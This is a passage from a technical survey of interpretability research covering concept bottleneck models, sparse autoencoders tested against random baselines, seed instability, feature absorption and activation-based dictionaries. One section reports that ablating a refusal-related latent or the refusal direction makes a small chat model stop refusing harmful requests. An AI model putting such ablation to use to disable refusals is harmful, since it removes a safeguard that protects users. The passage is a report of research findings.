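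High accuracy doesn't confirm that the concepts are the right ones. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law. The models still classified pictures from 100 everyday categories with over 85% accuracy.

If both steps are linear, the prediction W_F (W_c z) equals (W_F W_c) z, which is a single linear classifier. Suppose the right class score is the first feature minus the second, and the two concepts are "senate" = (1, 1) and "oboe" = (1, −2). Then ⅓ senate + ⅔ oboe gives (1, −1), the required direction. The last layer can combine almost any set of entries in this way, whatever their names.

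Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) proved a general version in *VLG-CBM*. With k random entries in d dimensions, the expected squared error in reproducing any linear classifier is at most proportional to 1 − k/d, and it is zero once k reaches d. They proposed limiting the number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. Here are the accuracies with an average of five per class, where "random" means a concept layer that nobody trained:

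| Pictures and image model | Random | LF-CBM (an earlier method) | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The limit mostly works, because random concepts fall far behind. But in the last row, random concepts still beat an established method by 15 points.

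VLG-CBM itself then failed a similar test. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gave it random words as concepts for the bird pictures, and it came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted network with only one or two concepts per prediction. The labels were at fault. To save effort, VLG-CBM looks for each concept only in pictures of the classes it was assigned to, so a random word assigned to cardinals becomes another name for "cardinal". Limiting the number of concepts per prediction cannot reveal this problem, because one such concept is enough to identify the class.

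*Waffling around for Performance* (2023) had already shown a similar failure outside bottleneck models. Adding random words or characters to class names helped CLIP as much as adding descriptions written by GPT.

### Proposed remedies

When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept without regard to class, the advantage of random words mostly disappeared. Real concepts were then slightly better at about five concepts per prediction. Results improved further when the researchers took the concepts from the network itself, by training a sparse autoencoder on its activations and having GPT-4.1 name the latents and label pictures for them. The resulting model reached 73.7% on the birds, against 69.1% for the repaired VLG-CBM and 76.7% for the unrestricted network. With ten or more concepts per prediction, however, random words caught up again.

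Tapli and colleagues instead put a nonlinear function into the concept layer, so that the two steps no longer reduce to one. Using random words as concepts then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The model was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the named concepts cannot be its only source of information. They also propose scoring a concept list before training. For each picture, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts and compute the entropy of their scores, which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when none do. On everyday pictures, the entropy was 3.66 for suitable concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On bird pictures, the gap was much narrower (4.31, 4.49 and 4.55), even though people had chosen the suitable concepts specifically to describe birds.

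Another check tests for leakage, meaning information about the class that reaches the last layer without being part of the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, which should reduce accuracy to chance. It also replaces the model's concept scores with the true values, which should raise accuracy. Accuracy rose for three of the methods but fell sharply for LF-CBM, whose last layer had relied on other information in the scores.

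Leakage also depends on the data. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), VLG-CBM largely avoided leakage on one dataset, but its leakage reached 92% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Low leakage does not always mean that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for a model called ECBM because the model predicts the label from the image instead.

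### Testing one concept at a time

Human-chosen concepts are still useful. A researcher can write the list before seeing any results, which leaves less room to read a pattern into them afterwards, and anyone can read the list. Researchers can also test each concept separately. When Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, accuracy at recognising glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at recognising gender fell only from 97% to 96%. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that their model misclassified because it wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

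Kim and colleagues tested a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, a case in which experts knew what to look for. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the model did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

Such tests can only cover concepts on the list. Bau and colleagues point out that a neuron scores poorly if it detects a concept that people would understand but Broden lacks. The problem is harder to notice when the missing concept resembles a listed one, because the method returns the listed one instead. SpLiCE lost accuracy on animal species such as the red-breasted merganser, which its one- and two-word phrases could not describe, and improved considerably once the team added the species names.

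One can estimate how much a concept list leaves out by predicting the network's answers twice on the same images, once from the concepts and once from the full activations. The gap in accuracy indicates how much is missing, but not which concepts. The first prediction has to use labels that people assigned to the images, because concept scores computed from the activations could already contain the missing information and make an incomplete list look complete.

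## Sparse autoencoders compared with random dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to avoid the limits of a concept list because nobody chooses the SAE's entries in advance. If an SAE has an entry for French legal terms, the model presumably represents them, even if no researcher thought to look for them.

This reasoning assumes that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions. A network could store that many because a high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and features that rarely occur together seldom interfere. But even if the assumption is true, training rewards an SAE for rebuilding activations from few entries, not for finding the model's own features. In the dog, car and tram example, the same activation had two exact descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues point out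 that mathematicians have long known that learning a sparse dictionary from data may have no unique answer. Comparing the SAE with a dictionary of random entries is one way to test whether the training found anything.

### How a latent gets a name and a score

Language models usually check the descriptions of latents as well as write them. Korznikov and colleagues applied this procedure to 200 randomly chosen latents per SAE:

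1. Collect up to 15 texts that activate the latent most strongly.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what the texts share, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the latent at various strengths and 50 are random texts that do not.
4. Give the description to a second GPT-4o-mini, which predicts for each text whether it activates the latent.

The automatic interpretability score is the share of correct predictions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

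score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

Here yₘ records whether text m activates the latent, ŷₘ is the prediction, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree. Guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that, on a similar test, the neurons of a small conventional model score 0.565 and those of a model designed to keep few neurons active score 0.866.

A latent that responds to a single word can easily get a perfect score, because its description is easy to write and to apply. A description that is too broad also lowers the score only slightly. Suppose a latent responds only to knee injuries and its description is "medical terms". If one in 50 random texts mentions medicine, the judge makes one mistake in 100 predictions. The score depends only on when the latent is active, which the encoder determines, so it does not test the entry's direction or whether the model uses it.

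### Good reconstructions from the wrong entries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known feature directions. They then trained four types of SAE, with settings matched to the data, and counted how many of those directions each recovered. Three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered only 7–9%, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the data.

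The low figures therefore don't apply to SAEs in general. Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artifact of their artificial setting, because TopK had no comparable advantage on real activations. But TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial dataset whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. Its average best cosine similarity with the true features was 0.83 in the better of two settings, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other SAE types.

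A rough calculation shows that a dictionary can partly reconstruct activations without containing any of the right features. Suppose that activations are spread evenly over all directions in 2,304 dimensions, the size used by Gemma-2-2B, and that the dictionary has 73,728 random entries. The cosines between an activation and the entries have a standard deviation of 1/48. The 160 highest cosines are at least 2.85 standard deviations above zero, and their squares add up to s ≈ 0.69. Because these 160 entries all point partly in the direction of the same activation, they overlap, and the best weighted sum of them explains about s/(1 + s), or 41%, of the activation's squared length.

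When Korznikov and colleagues fixed an SAE's dictionary entries at uniformly random directions and trained only its other parameters, the explained variance was 0.43 for one type of SAE and 0.46 for another. For Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 0.3 for a dictionary 32 times that size, and the measured values were 0.27 and 0.29. The agreement may be partly luck, because real activations are not evenly spread. Still, the results suggest judging an explained variance of 0.85 against roughly 0.4 rather than zero.

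### Three SAEs with random parts

For the main comparison, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations while restricting one component. The **frozen decoder** variant keeps the decoder's random entries fixed, and the encoder learns when to use them. In the **soft-frozen decoder** variant, each entry can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8. The **frozen encoder** variant fixes the random weights that determine when each latent is active, and the decoder learns what each latent adds to the reconstruction.

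They scored each SAE on how well it rebuilt activations and on three further tests: the interpretability score, sparse probing, and an editing test called RAVEL. Sparse probing picks the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without a concept, then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the concept from that latent alone. In RAVEL, researchers transfer some latent values from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French.

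These are results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

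The paper's abstract compares baselines with the fully trained SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, while the probing score comes from the frozen decoder. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The soft-frozen decoder was worse at probing. The frozen decoder was far worse at editing and explained only 0.57 to 0.58 of the variance, depending on the type of SAE, against 0.85 for the trained SAE.

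The frozen encoder, whose latents respond to random projections of the activation, also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of the baselines' latents still had descriptions that a reader might take for learned concepts, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

An edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because the score averages whether the edit changed the intended fact and whether it left other facts alone. One frozen decoder for Llama-3-8B confirms this. It explained none of the variance and its probing score was exactly 0.500, yet its editing score was 0.485. The trained SAE of the same type scored only 0.527. On Llama, and at layer 19 of Gemma, the editing test therefore barely distinguishes any SAE from one that does nothing. The test is more informative at layer 12 of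 Gemma, where the trained SAE scores 0.22 above the 0.5 baseline and the frozen decoder only 0.05 above it.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained SAEs with the baselines across models and layers. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each SAE had only three training runs, so a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the SAE and the baseline perform equally well.

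### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

The soft-frozen decoder is the baseline that comes closest to the trained SAE, but it has considerable room to learn. Let w be an entry's random starting direction and v any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. The entry may become

0.8 w + 0.6 v

because this vector has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with w. Training can choose v freely. If v is one of the model's features, the entry has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, which is 29 standard deviations above chance in 2,304 dimensions.

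Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the entries cannot align with the model's features. The calculation rules out very close matches, but a dictionary whose entries had cosines of 0.6 with those features would still contain a lot of learned information.

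Their own tests with tighter limits show how much this freedom matters. All of these SAEs start from evenly random directions:

| Minimum cosine with the start | Free component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
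| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Removing the decoder's last 0.31 of freedom lowers explained variance and editing scores much more than all the earlier tightening. The soft-frozen decoder's good editing score is therefore mostly due to what its entries learned. Probing scores barely change, probably because probing uses only the latents' activity and the encoder is free to learn in every row.

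The limit of 0.8 was based on how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of training, the SAE's explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most entries were still close to their random starting directions. This is good evidence that explained variance can be high without entries moving far, but it doesn't show that the small movements are meaningless.

The frozen decoder in the first table is only partly random. Its entries come from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations, so they tend to point in the directions in which activations vary most. Matching the covariance raised the explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

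In an early abstract of their paper, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the abstract for ICML 2026, they conclude only that current metrics cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The results support this narrower conclusion, most clearly for the interpretability score.

### SAEs trained on untrained transformers

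Another baseline randomizes the model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. A second did the same but kept the trained vocabulary vectors, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token.

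Llama-3.1-70B described 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether the marked tokens in a set of texts were the ones that activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at most depths, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher.

Scores fall sharply in the control, where the word "span" has no consistent vector, and this helps explain the result. In an untrained transformer, "span" still begins as the same vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector to later layers, so an SAE can find a direction for it. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. Latents from random models usually responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

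Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* give the same explanation, that latents for single words are the easiest to describe. They also cite a 2023 Anthropic experiment on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the latents stood for single tokens, and the researchers could not find sensible descriptions for most of the others. Heap and colleagues note that the interpretability scores in that experiment did distinguish the trained model from the random one.

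Heap and colleagues consider two further explanations. The text may already be a sparse mixture, since most words and topics are absent from most sentences. If the input is x = Dz, with only a few nonzero numbers in z, then multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same few features with different directions. Alternatively, a random network may create sparse structure. When the team passed inputs through a small random network, SAEs could rebuild its outputs from fewer active latents, even when the inputs were pure noise. These experiments do not settle which explanation matters more in a transformer.

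A random model may be an unusually strong baseline for language because individual words already have meanings. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork is not tied to any single move in the input.

A latent in an untrained transformer can be accurately named "span", since the activation does carry that information, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model learned the concept. It would be more informative to compare only latents that respond to many different words. Heap and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between trained and random models is larger for these latents.

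### How much can the benchmarks resolve?

A small gap between a trained SAE and a random one can mean that the two are similar or that the test is too noisy to tell them apart. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds gave the smallest difference between two single runs that one can trust:

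| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 latents, 5 datasets | 0.012 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.016 |
| Probing, 1 latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 |

The frozen decoder's headline probing score was 0.029 below the trained SAE's, which is less than the smallest reliable difference of 0.035 (first row). With five latents, the gap was 0.052, more than four times the smallest reliable difference for that test. The apparent near match therefore came from a noisy version of the test. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but their scores also include variation between training runs.

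Chanin also checked whether the tests measure an SAE's true quality, using SAEs trained on artificial activations with known features. Probing results tracked true quality fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could represent. But on the easiest version of the probing test, nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, even though their average cosine with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A random baseline could match a trained SAE on such a test because both score near the maximum.

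Two other tests failed badly. Spurious correlation removal deletes the latents linked to an unwanted clue, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of the bias disappears. In its usual setting, this test ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents linked to one class and checks whether this affects the other classes. With 50 or more latents deleted, scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, so an SAE that had learned almost nothing could score highest.

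Chanin could not validate the automatic interpretability score this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. The score is repeatable, but it is still uncertain whether a higher score means a better dictionary.

### Recovered features that never become active

Tests with known features usually count a feature as recovered if some dictionary entry has a high cosine similarity with it. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tested whether such entries also respond to their features. Bal used a toy network that stores 22 features in eight numbers, and two SAEs with 128 entries each, one good and one deliberately poor. Bal gave the network inputs with only one feature present, checked whether the matching entry became active, and measured the effect of removing that entry.

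In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 features (77%) were causally inert, meaning that the matching entry never became active. Bal identifies only one of those 17 as having passed a cosine of 0.90, although the abstract says that up to 77% of the features that passed were inert. In a second, more tightly controlled run, 18 features passed in the poor SAE and three of them were inert. In the good SAE, all 22 passed and two were inert, with cosines above 0.999.

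These near-perfect matches failed because the network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. The SAE learned one entry for each pair, and because its latents cannot be negative, the entry was active for one feature and never for the other. Bal ignored the sign of the cosine when matching, as is customary, so the same entry counted as a match for both. Moving the activation in the opposite direction to the entry still strengthened the second feature, so the entry could be used to steer that feature but not to detect it.

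Bal repeated the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small with 83 concepts, each defined by hand-written sentences. Even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, only seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. One entry was the closest to eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, much like the hub vectors in LatentLens. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often a match is inert, but checking whether an entry is ever active takes almost no effort and would catch the inert ones.

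### Where SAEs do better

Korznikov and colleagues describe their paper as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Trained SAEs beat the random baselines in most of the paper's comparisons, and the fully frozen baselines often lost by a wide margin. A better reason to use an SAE than beating these baselines would be that it does something useful that simpler methods cannot.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that SAEs at first looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but that simple methods achieved similar results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering a model toward a chosen concept and found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs.

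Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels caused much of this failure. A language model wrote the descriptions of the SAE latents in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen instead named latents of an SAE for Gemma-2-9B with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites. For each latent-tag pair, they measured how well the latent's activity predicted the tag. They then dropped latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the best 50 pairs, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

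With these changes, steering came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but prompting still worked better. The improvement shows that a useful entry can look useless under a bad label. However, people supplied the tags, which weakens the claim that SAEs avoid human bias. The comparison with LoRA is also biased towards the SAE, because the procedure keeps only concepts for which the SAE has a good latent, while AxBench tested LoRA on other concepts.

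SAEs have also succeeded in image classification. In De Santis and colleagues' bird classifiers, concepts taken from an SAE worked better than concepts listed by a language model, at least when each prediction used few concepts.

### What a fair random baseline holds fixed

The right baseline depends on the claim. Randomising an SAE's entries while keeping the language model unchanged tests whether the entries matter. To test whether the language model learned what the SAE finds, one should randomise the model's weights and train the SAE as usual. An SAE could pass one test and fail the other. For example, an SAE trained on a random transformer may find real directions for single words that a frozen random decoder lacks, even though the transformer has learned nothing.

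Apart from the part being tested, the SAE and its random baseline should have the same number of latents, the same number active per input, and the same training data and budget. The number of latents matters because most tests use the best-scoring latent, and among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The judge, the prompts and the choice of test texts should also be identical. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three of their baselines alongside every new SAE, with several seeds, and reporting the gap between the SAE and the baselines separately for each test.

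Their results suggest reporting the fully frozen decoder next to the soft-frozen one, once with its entries drawn evenly and once with them drawn using the covariance of the activations. The difference between these two versions shows how much of the score comes from the overall shape of the data. The results also suggest including the score of an SAE that does nothing in each table, since this is 0.5 for both editing and probing.

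The baseline should also include any selection step. Jørgensen and Hansen picked 50 pairs from a very large number of combinations of latents and tags. Putting a frozen SAE through the same selection would show how much of the steering performance comes from the learned dictionary and how much comes from searching a large dictionary with good labels.

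## Sparse autoencoders that differ in seed, size or training data

A trained SAE can beat every random baseline and still be one of many dictionaries that fit the same activations about equally well. A latent found in one SAE, such as one for French legal terms, may not appear in another SAE with different random starting weights, size or training text.

### Two runs with different seeds

The seed is the number that determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed differed.

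Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder vectors, which are the dictionary's entries. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding, since the best match expected by chance would be about 0.16.

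Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Adding more runs slowly increased the share of latents with counterparts, but with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while more latents, or more active latents per input, reduced it. ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activation strength overlapped more than TopK SAEs. In earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs for GPT-2, more than 90% of latents appeared in both runs.

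Some unshared latents are interpretable. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865, although the cosine similarity between the latent and its partner in the other SAE was only about 0.10. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but a single SAE will miss some latents that are easy to name.

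In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) examined what the unshared latents contribute. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with 42%, because the team compared only decoder vectors and used a different model and a smaller dictionary.

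The latents that almost never recurred also contributed less to the explained variance. Deleting them barely reduced it, even when the team deleted four times as many of them as stable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Their descriptions were more often about spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% of those for stable latents.

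An entry can also fail to recur because two SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. In four dimensions, for example, one dictionary could contain the four axes, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and another could contain (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Each set spans the whole space, but no cosine between them exceeds 0.5, so no entries would match at a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues present evidence that something similar happens in GPT-2. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable entries by their direction worked almost as well on another SAE. But the unstable entries spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, so two SAEs can agree on this region and still disagree on nearly all the individual directions a reader would want to label.

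### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied SAE size instead. They called a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning its units cannot be broken down further. They used two methods to test whether SAEs are complete and whether their latents are atomic.

The first, stitching, inserts a latent from one SAE into another and measures the change in error, which is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. If a latent from a larger SAE lowers the smaller one's error, it adds information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the team calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice. Such a latent, which the team calls a reconstruction latent, can replace its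 counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the team sorted latents by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, latents below 0.7 were usually novel.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. One of these novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. On text where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher.

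Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that larger SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent per object. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations, although they add no information.

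To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the entries of the first. The meta-SAE rebuilt 49,152 entries for GPT-2 from 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each. The entry for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of an entry's meta-latents and asked it to pick the entry's own description from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

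The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the entries. Four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% if the entries were evenly spread, by the same kind of estimate as for random dictionaries, so the decomposition captures real structure. It still leaves 45% of the variance unexplained. Writing "Einstein" as a sum also does not show that the model computes it as one. The model might use the Einstein direction as a unit that happens to lie near the directions for science and Germany.

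### A first-letter latent that skips "short"

The same pressure toward fewer active latents can leave gaps in a latent that seems easy to understand. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied latents that indicate a word's first letter, because anyone can check which letter is correct. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word.

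On "short", latent 1085 activates instead. It responds to variants of this one word, and its dictionary entry contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. This component is about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Deleting latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but deleting it made little difference once the researchers had removed the S component from its entry. They call this feature absorption because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

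Training favours absorption because it reduces the total latent strength needed to rebuild an activation. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Rebuilding the activation s + w with two separate latents takes a total strength of 2. A single latent with the dictionary entry (s + w)/√2 rebuilds it exactly with a strength of 1.41. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE loses nothing by leaving the general "starts with S" latent off. In a toy network with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

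Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents absorb a feature together. Reading the top-activating examples for latent 6510 would not reveal the problem, since they all start with S. The cases in which a latent fails to fire matter if someone relies on it to detect, say, deception.

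Absorption is probably not the main reason why sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different latents. When fewer latents are active, absorption gets worse, but Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap between seeds increases.

### Chat data and the refusal direction

An SAE can only learn what occurs in its training text, and because it has a limited number of latents, it is unlikely to use one for something rare. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested this on refusals in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. The refusal direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones. Earlier research had shown that removing this direction from the activations makes models stop refusing, so a good dictionary should be able to represent it.

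The team trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same layer, one on web text from the Pile and one on conversations with chatbots. By the usual measure, each was somewhat better on its own kind of text:

| Training text | Variance explained, chats | Variance explained, web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 80.8% |

These figures don't show how much the two SAEs differ on refusals. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction at least as well as 32 latents from the web SAE combined. The chat SAE's most important latents responded to the end of harmful or harmless requests, while one of the web SAE's most important latents responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry. Removing the direction of the best chat latent from the model bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

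An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, so the training text mattered more than the model. The main weakness is that only one SAE was trained per combination of model and dataset. Since changing the seed alone changes many latents, chance could explain part of the gap, though probably not a factor of more than 32.

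*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports a similar advantage for medicine. Its SAEs for Gemma 2, trained on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the general Gemma Scope SAEs. They also had more specific latents, such as ones for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear, while examples from Gemma Scope on medical text included latents for the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". The medical SAEs' reconstruction error was also harder to predict with a linear formula, which suggests they missed fewer directions.

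O'Neill and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer single-domain SAEs to ever larger general ones. The medical SAEs would presumably lose their advantage on other text, as the chat SAE did. In addition, much of their training text is exam questions in a uniform format, which are easier to reconstruct than medical writing in general.

### Dictionaries made of real activations

Instead of learning entries by gradient descent and naming them afterwards, Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, use activations themselves as entries, as LatentLens does. They build the dictionary in one pass over a text collection:

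1. Approximate the next activation with a few entries from the current dictionary. A procedure called matching pursuit picks the entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left.
2. If the remaining error exceeds a threshold, add the activation to the dictionary, labelled with its text and token.
3. Move on to the next activation.

ITDA combines contextual entries with a sparse sum, which helps keep near-synonyms from filling the list. It needs only about a million tokens, while SAEs use hundreds of millions, and building a dictionary for GPT-2 took about eight minutes instead of two to eight hours. The team could therefore build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters.

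On Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations more accurately than ReLU SAEs but less accurately than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it did much worse than SAEs. Its ready-made labels can also mislead, because they show where an entry came from but not which property of that text matters. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, an entry from the token "surprising" does respond to words of surprise, but an entry from the token "a" in a text about helping students with homework responds most strongly to offers of help rather than to the word "a".

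Because entries are pieces of text, one can compare two models' dictionaries by counting shared entries. Leask and colleagues used this method to match each layer of one copy of GPT-2 to the most similar layer of another copy with a different random initialization. They matched 88% of layers correctly for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, compared with 87% and 78% for the best earlier method. Whole models of the same size shared 56 to 59% of their combined entries, while small and medium models shared 46 to 47%.

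Building the dictionary does not require a random start, so the seed problem largely disappears. But the order of the texts matters, because an activation is added only if those already in the dictionary cannot reconstruct it. Two researchers who process the same texts in the same order will get the same dictionary, but this agreement is not evidence that its entries are the model's own units.

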